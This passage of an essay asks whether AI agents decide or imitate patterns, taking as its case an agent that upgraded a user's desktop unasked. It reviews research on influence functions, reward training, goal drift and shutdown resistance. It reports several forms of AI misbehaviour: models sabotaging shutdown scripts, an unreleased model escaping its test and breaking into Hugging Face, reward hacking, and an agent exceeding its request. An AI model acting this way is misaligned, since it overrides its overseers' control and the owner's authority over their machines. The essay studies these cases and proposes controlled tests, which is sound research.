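Even the desktop's address probably appears in the training text. Home networks take their addresses from the same few reserved ranges, so the text may well mention it many times in connection with other people's computers. But no training document could have contained the fact that Shlegeris's desktop had that address that evening.

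This rules out verbatim recall of the session, but not much more. Language models have components, called induction heads, that can copy a string from earlier in the input. A model that had learned the form of an ssh command could have logged in by copying the address into it. Restarting the upgrade in the background took a little more, since the model had to match a remedy to a problem, but many forum answers give this remedy for dropped connections. The session looks most like the model adapting familiar procedures to a new machine.

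### Which documents does an output depend on?

Researchers can test this picture by asking which training documents made an output more likely. The direct way would be to remove one document, train the whole model again and see how much the probability of the output changes. Nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the effect from the trained model alone. The influence of a document $z$ on an output is

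$$I(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta f^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $f$ is the log-probability of the output and $L(z)$ is the prediction penalty on the document. The two gradients, marked $\nabla$, measure how fast $f$ and $L(z)$ change as each weight changes. The Hessian matrix $H$ measures how sharply the overall penalty on the training data curves in each direction, so its inverse amplifies changes to the weights that barely raise that penalty.

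Suppose a model had only two weights, with a curvature of 2 for the first and 1 for the second, and the output's log-probability rose by 2 per unit of the first weight and by 1 per unit of the second. A document whose penalty depends only on the first weight, falling by 1 per unit, has an influence of −(2 × ½ × −1) = 1, so counting it more heavily in training makes the output more likely. A document whose penalty depends only on the second weight, rising by 1 per unit, has an influence of −1, so counting it more heavily makes the output less likely. In a real model, the curvature matrix $H$ has billions of rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it.

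Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, did this for models with up to 52 billion weights. They examined many answers from an AI assistant and found no clear case in which it had copied a whole sentence, or the flow of ideas in a paragraph, from a training document. To check that their method could detect copying, they also tried six famous passages, including the Gettysburg Address, and each time the most influential documents contained the exact passage. Ordinary answers depended slightly on each of a great many documents.

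The training documents that most influenced an answer differed with model size. In one traced answer, an assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential documents shared words like "continue" and "existing" with the answer but had little to do with its subject. For the largest model, the top document was a science fiction scene in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and the next described a man struggling to survive in a desert. As models grew, English documents also had more influence on translated versions of the same exchange, an effect that shared strings of words can't explain.

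Grosse and colleagues concluded that such role-playing comes from imitation rather than sophisticated planning. This supports the pattern view, but the pattern is far more abstract than a string of words. They also found that documents did almost nothing to make a model more likely to name George Washington as the first president unless they mentioned the office before his name.

Terminal work has more in common with the questions that Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They asked each of two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. Then they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each answer.

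The answer itself appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. Documents further down the ranking contained steps of the answer for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so the answers weren't simply missing from the sample.

The documents that ranked high for mathematics often showed how to do the calculation. Code or a formula for computing the slope of a line appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. Factual questions mostly lacked this correlation, as did control questions that only looked like mathematics.

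Pages from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, were about ten times as common near the top of the ranking as in the data overall. Some of those sites are for people who run Linux machines, so models may well learn administration the same way, though Ruis and colleagues tested only mathematics.

The researchers sampled a small part of the pretraining data and ignored later training. They acknowledge that the models could instead depend on rare documents outside the sample, but think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They don't claim that models never retrieve answers.

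### Can influence functions find the right documents?

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions by retraining models. They removed every sentence with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction, from a body of text. They trained one model on the full text and another on what was left, and confirmed that only the first learned the property. Then they checked whether influence functions picked out the removed sentences. On average, the methods found relevant sentences, but not always ones with the property, and the results varied with the property, the size of the model and the method.

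These were small GPT-2-type models, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, which is one reason for caution. Another is that a plain keyword search has beaten one influence method at finding documents that state a given fact, as Sindlinger and colleagues point out. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) also concludes that relying on a single type of method may give an incomplete view.

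The exact percentages from Ruis and colleagues therefore deserve less trust than the contrast between facts and mathematics, because the same method produced both sides of that contrast. In their own retraining check, which used data from a later stage of training, removing the most influential documents lowered accuracy significantly more than removing the same number at random.

Some experiments change the training text instead of using influence functions. Misra and Mahowald, whose work Sindlinger and colleagues review, removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from the training text, and models still learned the construction from related phrases. By contrast, when Oba and colleagues inserted made-up words into training text, models learned to use them only from direct examples. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models learn better from ordinary text, code and mathematics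 if they train first on abstract, structured data. The benefit of that first stage can hardly come from learning phrases or facts.

Models apply what they have learned unevenly, though. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 common and rare versions of the same tasks. It decoded a simple cipher 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, although the steps are identical. The same group later found a weaker version of the effect in OpenAI's o1, which had much more reward training.

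Tests on software suggest that memorisation plays a part too. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real bug reports from public software projects. Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave models only the report, without the project's files, and asked which file contained the bug. The models got up to 76% right for projects in the benchmark and up to 53% for projects outside it. They may have guessed some answers from the report's wording, but the gap is hard to explain unless they remembered the particular projects.

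If administration is similar, an agent will be more reliable on an ordinary Ubuntu desktop than on an unusual machine, and it may try the ordinary procedure there anyway. This is only weak evidence that agents don't decide, because people also do worse at unfamiliar versions of familiar tasks.

### Does training on prediction rule out goals?

Developers train language models to predict text. This objective determines how a network is scored, but not how the network achieves its score, so people can't infer from it alone that the models have no goals, though many do. Suppose the text records games between strong chess players. A network can predict the next move fairly well from which moves are common. To do better, it would have to work out which moves are good, and one way is to represent where they lead. Similarly, what an expert types next in a terminal depends on what she is trying to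 achieve. A network might predict her command by representing her goal and finding a command that serves it, or it might rely on shallower regularities. Training penalizes both methods equally if they make the same predictions, because the penalty, $-\log p$, depends only on the probability $p$ that the network gave to the text that came next.

The opposite inference, that a model trained for reward must want reward, fails for the same reason. We can know that reward changed the weights without knowing what the changed weights compute. Still, reward training can select whole sequences of actions by their results, which training to predict existing text can't do.

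Suppose the task is to repair a boot menu, and a program awards 1 if the machine then starts and 0 if it doesn't. After several attempts, a basic form of reward training changes the weights for each attempt by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(R-b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p(a_t \mid h_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the token the model produced at step $t$, $h_t$ is all the text before it, $R$ is the attempt's reward, $b$ is the average reward and $\eta$ is a small constant. If two of eight attempts succeed, $b$ is 0.25. Every token in a successful attempt gets a push of 0.75 upwards, and every token in a failed one gets a push of 0.25 downwards.

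If people on forums often sign off halfway through a repair, pretraining makes an agent likely to do the same. Reward training should make this less likely, because an agent that signs off early loses the reward. The chance of stopping was very important in the ssh session, but Anthropic has published little about how much reward training Claude had received by September 2024, so its effect that evening is hard to estimate.

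The formula also gives credit to steps that did nothing useful. If both successful repairs happened to include an unnecessary disk check, that check gets the same push of 0.75. Over many attempts most of these accidents should cancel out, but some may persist as habits.

### Alexander's argument

Scott Alexander argues in *The Hugging Face Incident* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026) that training agents on tasks has revived an old worry about AI, that a machine told to make paperclips would turn the whole world into them. Language models had seemed to make this worry obsolete. They had no goals and only predicted text, which in practice meant imitating people, so a model told to imitate a nice person would be nice.

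Alexander thinks this was only a temporary reprieve, an argument he credits to the forecast *AI 2027*. Companies wanted agents that could finish complex tasks, so they added training in areas like coding, hacking and games. In his view, this training gives the system goals at several levels. It "wants" (his quotation marks) to succeed at its current task, to do the sorts of things that helped it succeed before, and to gain abilities that make it more successful in general.

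Alexander's main evidence is an incident from the same month. During an OpenAI test of hacking skills, with some of the usual safeguards off, an unreleased model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Alexander wrote that the model was looking for the test's answer key, which is consistent with training having shaped it to score well.

But the incident is weaker evidence that reward training caused the behaviour than that the behaviour occurred. A model trained on many accounts of break-ins might continue a hacking exercise with a break-in even without reward training. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to run the same test on a version of the model trained on the same text but without the reward training.

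Readers of Astral Codex Ten raised other objections. Some thought the case was a poor test of whether developers can make models behave, because the safeguards had been switched off. One compared language models to port scanners, simple programs that look for open network connections and can do harm if set up wrongly. Another joked about a car that "decided" to turn into a wall because of a bent rod in its steering. That is a fair criticism of the word, but a bent rod pulls a car the same way whatever is beside the road. By OpenAI's account, the attack took many thousands of separate actions, and such a simple fault wouldn't have produced that sequence.

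In the clearest example of reward's influence, which Alexander gives in a footnote, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 silently called a calculator to add 1 and 1 on about 5% of unrelated queries, apparently because training had somehow rewarded using the calculator. Imitation is a poor explanation, since people don't add 1 and 1 before answering an unrelated question. If Alexander is right about the cause, models' behaviour doesn't come only from training text.

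But adding 1 and 1 achieved nothing, so the behaviour looks like what Dung calls habitual control. Training can select an action because of its results without producing a model that selects actions because of their results. Alexander counts repeating what worked before as one kind of goal, but under Dung's distinction it would be a habit.

### Does reward training add anything new?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that reward training mostly makes models more likely to do what they could already do. They compared reward-trained models with the base models they came from, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. The reward-trained models did better when allowed a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were allowed a large number.

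For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts, and reward training raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate rises from 5% to 45%. With 100 attempts at each, the base model has a $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or about 99%, chance of solving each problem, while the reward-trained model can't average more than 50%.

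Liu and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect of reward training in *ProRL*. They trained a small model with rewards for much longer than usual, and it then solved some problems that the base model failed to solve however many attempts it had.

If Yue and colleagues are right, most of an agent's skills come from pretraining, which seems to favour the pattern view. But making good steps more likely matters a great deal in a long session. A model that takes a suitable step 90% of the time can complete a seventy-step task, but it does so without a mistake in only 0.06% of runs, too few for it to be useful as an agent. At 99% per step, the figure rises to 49% of runs.

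Their finding is also compatible with Alexander's claim, which is about which of a model's possible behaviours training favours. He can accept that all of those behaviours were there beforehand. If reward training makes a model more likely to finish tasks by any means that work, his argument doesn't depend much on whether the model first learned those means from a hacking guide.

### Can a decision come from training?

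Even if every step of the upgrade came from training, the agent could still have decided on it. A human administrator may have learned to use apt from the same guides, and picked up a colleague's habit of updating any machine she logs in to. We still say she decided to run the upgrade when we find out where she learned these things.

Sceptics can reply that the administrator understands why people upgrade machines, while a model has only the text that people with those reasons wrote. This is partly right, because someone who pastes a command from a forum without understanding it has decided to run the command but has hardly decided on its effects. The model was in the same position if it didn't connect the command with its effect. But learning from text doesn't show that it failed to make that connection, because guides explain what commands do as well as listing them.

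Some learned actions aren't decisions. A man who sets out for the shops on a Saturday and finds himself driving to the office would say he hadn't decided to go there. But his ability to steer comes from past driving just as much as the wrong turn does. The turn was mere habit because he took it without regard to where he was going. The upgrade would be mere habit too if the agent would have been just as ready to upgrade a machine that it knew the new packages would break. Knowing that the agent learned from guides doesn't tell us whether it would have been.

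## Do agents behave as if they pursue goals?

Psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed actions by making a reward unattractive and seeing whether the animal still works for it, a method called outcome devaluation. In a typical experiment, rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then feed the rats the same pellets away from the lever and inject them with a drug that makes them sick, so they come to dislike the pellets. Finally, the rats return to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

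The test works only if the lever no longer gives pellets. If it still did, even a rat acting from habit could learn from each unpleasant mouthful to press less. Without pellets, a rat can only use what it already knows, which is that pressing brought pellets and that pellets made it sick. If it presses less from the start, it has combined those two facts. Rats that have pressed the lever many hundreds of times often press about as much as rats that never got sick.

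Someone could run a similar test on the agent that upgraded Shlegeris's desktop by telling it that the upgrade is worthless. But that statement would become part of the text the model continues. People who have just read that an upgrade is pointless rarely run it, so a model that only imitated their terminal sessions might not run it either. A better test would separate the two steps, as the rat experiment did, by giving the model one fact about what the upgrade does and another about whether anybody wants that.

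Few experiments on language models come close to testing whether a system makes less effort once a result loses its value. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) told Gemini 2.0 Flash "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother" before it built a tower out of simulated blocks, and the model did worse. A system that works for results would respond this way, but so would a character in a story after hearing the same remark.

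### Changing what an action does

An experimenter can change which action leads to an outcome instead of lowering the outcome's value. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds on this idea by defining an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers cared more about price. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly isn't an agent under this definition, because it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe.

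Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse sets off to the right, its chance of reaching the cheese is

$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{right}) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and if it sets off to the left, 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips 75% of the time. The cheese hasn't moved, but the two figures swap. A mouse that knows about the ice and wants the cheese will set off to the left, while a mouse with a habit of going right will carry on as before.

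Kenton and colleagues accept the odd result that, by this definition, a thermostat is not an agent on its own but is one when considered together with its design process. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, but designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues treat most systems trained by reinforcement the same way, because the finished system follows a fixed rule and only the training process would have adapted.

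A language model's weights are also fixed, but the model can read about a change and respond to it within the same session. This makes it easy to test in the same way as people, by telling it what has changed. The ssh agent did adapt once, when it moved the upgrade into the background to get around the 15-second limit. This is weak evidence, because that is also the usual remedy on forums. A better test would be a change for which the training text offers no familiar remedy.

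### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a numerical measure based on Dennett's intentional stance. They measure how much better someone can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

Their method allows for a system that pursues the goal badly. If $U$ is the value of the outcome, $s$ the situation and $d$ the choice, the assumed goal predicts each choice with probability

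$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s]}}$$

This is the same formula that turns a model's scores into token probabilities, with expected value in place of the scores and $\beta$ in place of $1/T$. With $\beta$ at zero the choices are random, and as $\beta$ grows the system picks the best option ever more reliably. MacDermott and colleagues use whichever $\beta$ predicts the real choices best. For a single choice among $n$ options, the score is then

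$$\max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that direction a probability of 80%, so its average log-probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Giving each direction 50% yields −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moved at random would score zero. One that always headed for the cheese would score 0.69, as would one that always ran away from it, because $\beta$ can be negative. The score reflects how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are accidental, whether they are good or bad.

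MacDermott and colleagues demonstrated the measure on small problems. In a terminal, the random baseline would make it nearly useless for settling the dispute about the upgrade. Random typing almost never produces a working command, so assuming that the agent wanted an up-to-date desktop predicts its commands far better than random typing does, and so does assuming that it continues as such sessions usually do. Comparing the two assumptions with each other would be more useful. If the goal gives the agent's next step a probability of 60% and the usual pattern gives it 30%, that step adds log 2, or 0.69, in favour of the goal. If both give it 60%, the step adds nothing, however far both are above chance.

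### Do models use the skills they have?

A system can pursue a goal and still do badly because it lacks the skill. Everitt and colleagues tried to separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what its own skills would have allowed:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual} - \text{random}}{\text{best achievable with the model's capabilities} - \text{random}}$$

The models worked with simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. Much like the ssh agent, they wrote commands between tags and read the results. They could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10% of the block's height.

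One task was to build the tallest tower from two blocks. In another, the models were given the heights and had to plan how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, they also had to build the towers, while the program replaced about a fifth of their actions with random ones and sometimes inserted a Wikipedia excerpt into its replies. The last task combined measuring, planning and building.

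The researchers tested a model's skills separately to find out what it could have achieved. For the two-block tower, they asked it only to measure the height of one block, and recorded its errors. Then they simulated 10,000 times how tall its towers would be if it measured every block that carefully and used the two that seemed tallest.

Suppose two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, the model's towers average 16.5 cm, and they would have averaged 17 cm if the model had measured carefully. Then GD = (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that was worse at measuring and could have reached only 16.5 cm would score 1 with the same towers, because it did as well as it could.

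Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they also seemed to fall slightly short on the tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, taller than any block could be.

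The models ranked in roughly the same order on each task, and that order mostly matched how readily they rebuilt a tower after it fell. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly general property of a model. Urging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers but didn't close the gap.

This is good evidence about effort, but weaker evidence about whether a model chooses actions for their results. A model with a fixed habit of measuring every block ten times could score as well as one that measured until its estimate was reliable. Everitt and colleagues counted measurements as a sign of persistence, but noticed that weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same command. The forty or so commands the ssh agent ran during the upgrade could be persistence or a loop of this kind.

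A low score is also ambiguous. If developers trained a model to keep its output short, it may stop measuring early because it is pursuing that goal instead of the one in the prompt.

All eight models are now old. The researchers also left out reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they act, because these often invented the program's replies. A more recent study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), found that an agent in a grid world coped well with rearrangements that left the task equally hard, but that irrelevant objects resembling a goal affected its behaviour.

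### Keeping a goal and choosing one

Someone who has a goal returns to it after a distraction. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents do the same by putting four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Standing instructions gave each agent a goal, such as keeping the carbon emissions of the fund's companies low. The agent then received news articles and emails from unhappy investors that favoured profit instead, but no instruction to change its goal. The researchers measured how much this pressure reduced the proportion of its budget that the agent spent on shares that fit its goal. A fall from 80% without the pressure to 60% with it gave a drift score of 0.2.

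All four models drifted from their assigned goal. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and the agent was under pressure to cut emissions, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions and the pressure was to make a profit. The scores fell significantly when the instructions added that the assigned goal was the agent's one and only goal.

The researchers also told the agents to pursue profit temporarily as a step towards cutting emissions, and then to switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in any of 240 runs, though under the hardest conditions it kept a few shares it should have sold.

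To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the detour with an equally long message repeating a single token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main problem. When they filled the detour with examples of the agent replying in random strings, drift increased with the number of examples. This suggests that agents drift by copying their own earlier messages. However, most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

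Copying its own earlier actions can also make an agent look faithful to its goal. An agent that buys low-emission shares in the first round can keep buying them by repeating itself, whatever the emails say. Switching back at the right moment requires more than repetition, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this. By the same reasoning, the ssh agent's long run of checks is weaker evidence of a goal than when it noticed the new kernel was missing from the boot menu and did something new.

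Arike and colleagues gave their agents a goal, but nobody told the ssh agent to upgrade anything. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) examines which goals models choose for themselves. Five models played a potion-making game 50 times each, and the researchers compared them with 175 people. In each of 144 rounds, a player chose one of six potions to attempt, picked two or four ingredients in order, and learned whether the recipe was right. Players then took a surprise test on all six potions.

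People got 40% of their attempts right during the game and 64% in the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during the game but much worse in the test, because they tended to find one recipe and keep making it. Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly all the recipes.

The models that made the same potion every time, which Molinaro and colleagues describe as reward hacking, may just have had a different goal from most people. Repetition is sensible for a player who wants as many successes as possible and doesn't expect a test. It is harder to find a goal that explains why Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, favoured whichever potion came first in the list. The researchers had shuffled the list, so a potion's position was unrelated to the recipe.

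In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told six models that they had no task and could do what they wanted, and ran each three times. His scaffold started each agent ten times in a row and passed its notes from one cycle to the next. In seven of the 18 runs, the agents invented projects. One running OpenAI's o3 designed a search method modelled on ants and wrote a program to test it, although it had no way to run code. In the other eleven runs, the agents studied themselves, either through small experiments or through philosophical reflection. GPT-5 and o3 always chose projects, and Claude Opus 4.1 always chose philosophy.

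Szeider thinks these tendencies probably reflect the training data and the design of the models. Their consistency is also less impressive because he set the temperature at 0.2 or lower, which tends to make a model respond to the same prompt in much the same way. The prompt wasn't neutral, since it described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration". The agents couldn't stop, because the scaffold restarted them whatever they wrote.

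The ssh agent was in a similar position after it logged in. It had done what Shlegeris asked, and the scaffold would run whatever command it wrote next. Its next commands may be better evidence of what Claude tends to write in a terminal than of any aim it had for that desktop.

### Avoiding shutdown

The clearest sign that models act for an outcome comes from a debate about self-preservation. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. Some models disabled the shutdown script, and many readers concluded that these models wanted to survive.

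Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran each version 1,000 times, and counted how often the model complied immediately.

| Version of the test | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance word about a shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions say to allow a shutdown if a warning appears | 84% |
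| Instructions say that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that unclear instructions explain the behaviour better than a drive to survive does, though they don't rule out a mild preference for survival.

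Palisade's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that making the instruction to allow a shutdown more explicit reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown to finish the task. The models obeyed the instruction to allow a shutdown less often when it was in the standing instructions than in the user's message.

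The two groups also counted different things. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except immediate compliance, so the 16% of runs counted as failures in their second version include some in which the model only looked through files and others in which it tried to rename the shutdown script. Any estimate of how often agents go beyond their instructions depends on such definitions. For the ssh agent, someone could count from the first look at the disk space or only from the upgrade.

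The last row of the table is close to a devaluation test. After the model had submitted its answers, avoiding shutdown no longer helped with the task, and Gemini stopped doing it. In the first version, the model had tried to submit early, save its results or read the shutdown script. These actions look different in a terminal, but each might have kept the task from failing. When Gemini failed to comply in the second version, it always wrote that it needed to finish the task or at least keep its progress.

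Some readers of the post objected that resisting shutdown to finish a task is exactly what people who worry about AI expect from a system with almost any goal. One of the researchers replied that he worried much less about a goal from the user's prompt, because the user can override it, than about one that a model carries from one situation to another. Both sides assumed that the model was trying to finish the maths problems.

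Patterns could still explain this behavior. In a third of the failures in the first version and 89% of those in the second, Gemini's output included doubts about whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. One researcher compared its situation to an escape room where a voice warns that taking the key will end the game. A model continuing a story about an escape room would also generate attempts to get around the warning.

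### What behaviour leaves open

Many goals can fit the same behaviour. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese at all, or just not to be hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such goals are hard in general to tell apart without precise definitions, and that these definitions are highly impractical. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a score like MacDermott's only measures how well a formal model fits a system.

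The ssh agent might have wanted a working, up-to-date desktop, or it might have wanted output that looked like the end of a successful job. These goals lead to different behaviour when a command reports success but the machine is broken. An experimenter can create that situation many times and see what the agent does. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that it is hard to identify a goal in every detail, but overseers rarely need that much detail.

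A system that chooses actions for their outcomes relies on beliefs about what those actions will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) found in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that, even if the system's goal is known, different beliefs can produce the same behaviour until circumstances change.

Bellot and colleagues imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In its records, one treatment gives a good result for 60% of patients and the other for 40%. They give two sets of beliefs the AI could hold about how the treatments work, both of which reproduce the records exactly, including each patient's blood pressure. Then a new group of patients arrives who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a healthy level. Under the first set of beliefs, the usual treatment would succeed for 80% of these patients and the alternative for 20%. Under the second,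 the rates would be 40% and 80%. The AI has the same goal in both cases but would choose opposite treatments, and nobody could have predicted its choice from its record.

The argument assumes that the system always makes the best choice given its beliefs, which real agents don't. Bellot and colleagues show that past behaviour does rule out certain choices in some cases, especially if the new circumstances were common in the record. But the example is a reason not to judge an agent by its performance on ordinary machines. Someone who watched it upgrade a hundred idle desktops might correctly infer that it wants them to work, but they still wouldn't know what it would do with a server that mustn't restart, because that depends on what it believes about restarts.

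*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, focuses more on how researchers collect their evidence. It compares studies of AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and people took this as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. The researchers were fond of their animals and wrote down the most impressive moments, but they rarely asked how often such a combination would occur by chance.

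Herb Terrace hoped to show that his chimpanzee Nim could use language. He recorded every session, counted the signs, and found that the trainers were prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs asking repeatedly for an orange, which fits the simpler explanation that he kept signing until he got what he wanted.

Summerfield and colleagues don't deny that AI systems might scheme, but they want researchers to rely less on anecdotes, use proper controls and say in advance what a mundane explanation would predict. The story of the ssh agent has the weaknesses they describe. It is a single run that became known because it was funny, and the owner's word "impatient" is an interpretation of the log, much as "water bird" was an interpretation of Washoe's signs. The login banner announcing 227 updates may also have prompted the upgrade, as Nim's trainers prompted his signs.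 Running the session again without the banner would test this.

### A proposal for rerunning the session

The test described here is only a proposal, and its predictions are untested. The experimenters would copy a similar Ubuntu desktop into a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they could reset after each run. They would keep Shlegeris's scaffold and standing instructions, and start every run from the same text, just after the login. A run would end when the agent started an upgrade, sent a message without a command, or issued its thirtieth command. A program could record which of these happened, so nobody would have to interpret the agent's remarks.

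The experimenters would first run the original version many times to see how often it leads to an upgrade. Then they would change one thing at a time.

| Change | If the agent continues familiar text | If the agent selects actions for their outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The login banner doesn't mention updates | Fewer upgrades, because the prompt for them is gone | Fewer upgrades at first, but about as many in runs where the agent checks for updates itself |
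| The upgrade is worthless: the owner will erase the disk tonight | Little change | Hardly any upgrades |
| The machine is critical: it runs a clinic's appointments, and the last upgrade left it unable to start | Little change | Hardly any upgrades; the agent may report the updates to the owner instead |
| The user says to stop after logging in | Most runs end soon, because a sign-off is now the likely continuation | Most runs end if the agent aims to do what the user wants; some continue if it has an aim of its own |
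| The user adds an irrelevant remark of similar length | Little change | Little change |

The worthless upgrade and the critical machine best distinguish the two views. The explicit instruction to stop does little to distinguish them, but it would show how easily the owner could have prevented the accident. The irrelevant remark checks that merely adding a sentence doesn't change the agent's behaviour.

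The middle column is based on a fairly crude kind of pattern completion. A model that had learned how careful administrators treat a clinic's server might leave the server alone without considering what an upgrade would do. The experimenters could make this harder by splitting up the information, as psychologists do with rats. For example, the standing instructions might say that the owner will erase a computer called "maple" tonight, and the agent would find out only after logging in that this desktop is maple.

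Researchers could also change what the commands do, following Kenton and colleagues. They might make the usual upgrade command remove packages, have a script called "refresh" install the updates, and leave a note on the machine describing the change. An agent with the goal of installing the updates would run "refresh", while one following the familiar routine would run the usual command. If an agent kept choosing correctly across many unfamiliar setups like this, its choices would depend on what the commands do and not just on familiar patterns. It might still have learned to choose that way by predicting text.

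An agent could fail these tests because it misunderstood the note, so the experimenters should ask the model, in separate runs, what the usual command would do on this machine. Its upgrades are weak evidence about its goals if it answers wrongly, but they would be strong evidence of habit if it answers correctly and still upgrades just as often.

Palisade's results suggest trying several wordings and placing each in both the standing instructions and the user's message. A clinic's server that turns up during a small errand may look contrived, so the experimenters should also read what the model writes for signs that it suspects a test, as Gemini often did.

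They would need a lot of runs. If the original version led to an upgrade 50% of the time and a changed version 35% of the time, the difference would be about three standard errors with 200 runs of each, but only about one with 20. The original session can't replace these runs, because even if the agent upgraded the desktop only one time in twenty, people would have heard about a run in which it did.

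Ideally, the experimenters would use the version of Claude that Shlegeris used in September 2024. Results from newer models would be more relevant to people who run agents now, but they would be only indirect evidence about what happened that evening, because the models and their training have changed since then.

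## Is there a decision inside the model before the command appears?

Different inner workings can produce the same commands, so watching an agent from the outside can't fully explain them. A language model does a great deal of arithmetic to turn its input text into a probability for each possible next token. Anyone who has the model's weights can record the intermediate numbers, change some of them, and see how this affects the output.

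The model processes each token through a series of layers, keeping a list of numbers called the hidden state (2,880 numbers in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B). Each layer adds to the values in this list, partly by drawing on the hidden states of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the list into scores for possible next tokens. If anything like a decision to upgrade Shlegeris's desktop existed before the command appeared, it was somewhere in these numbers.

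### Reading information and changing it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from hidden states. The simplest type computes

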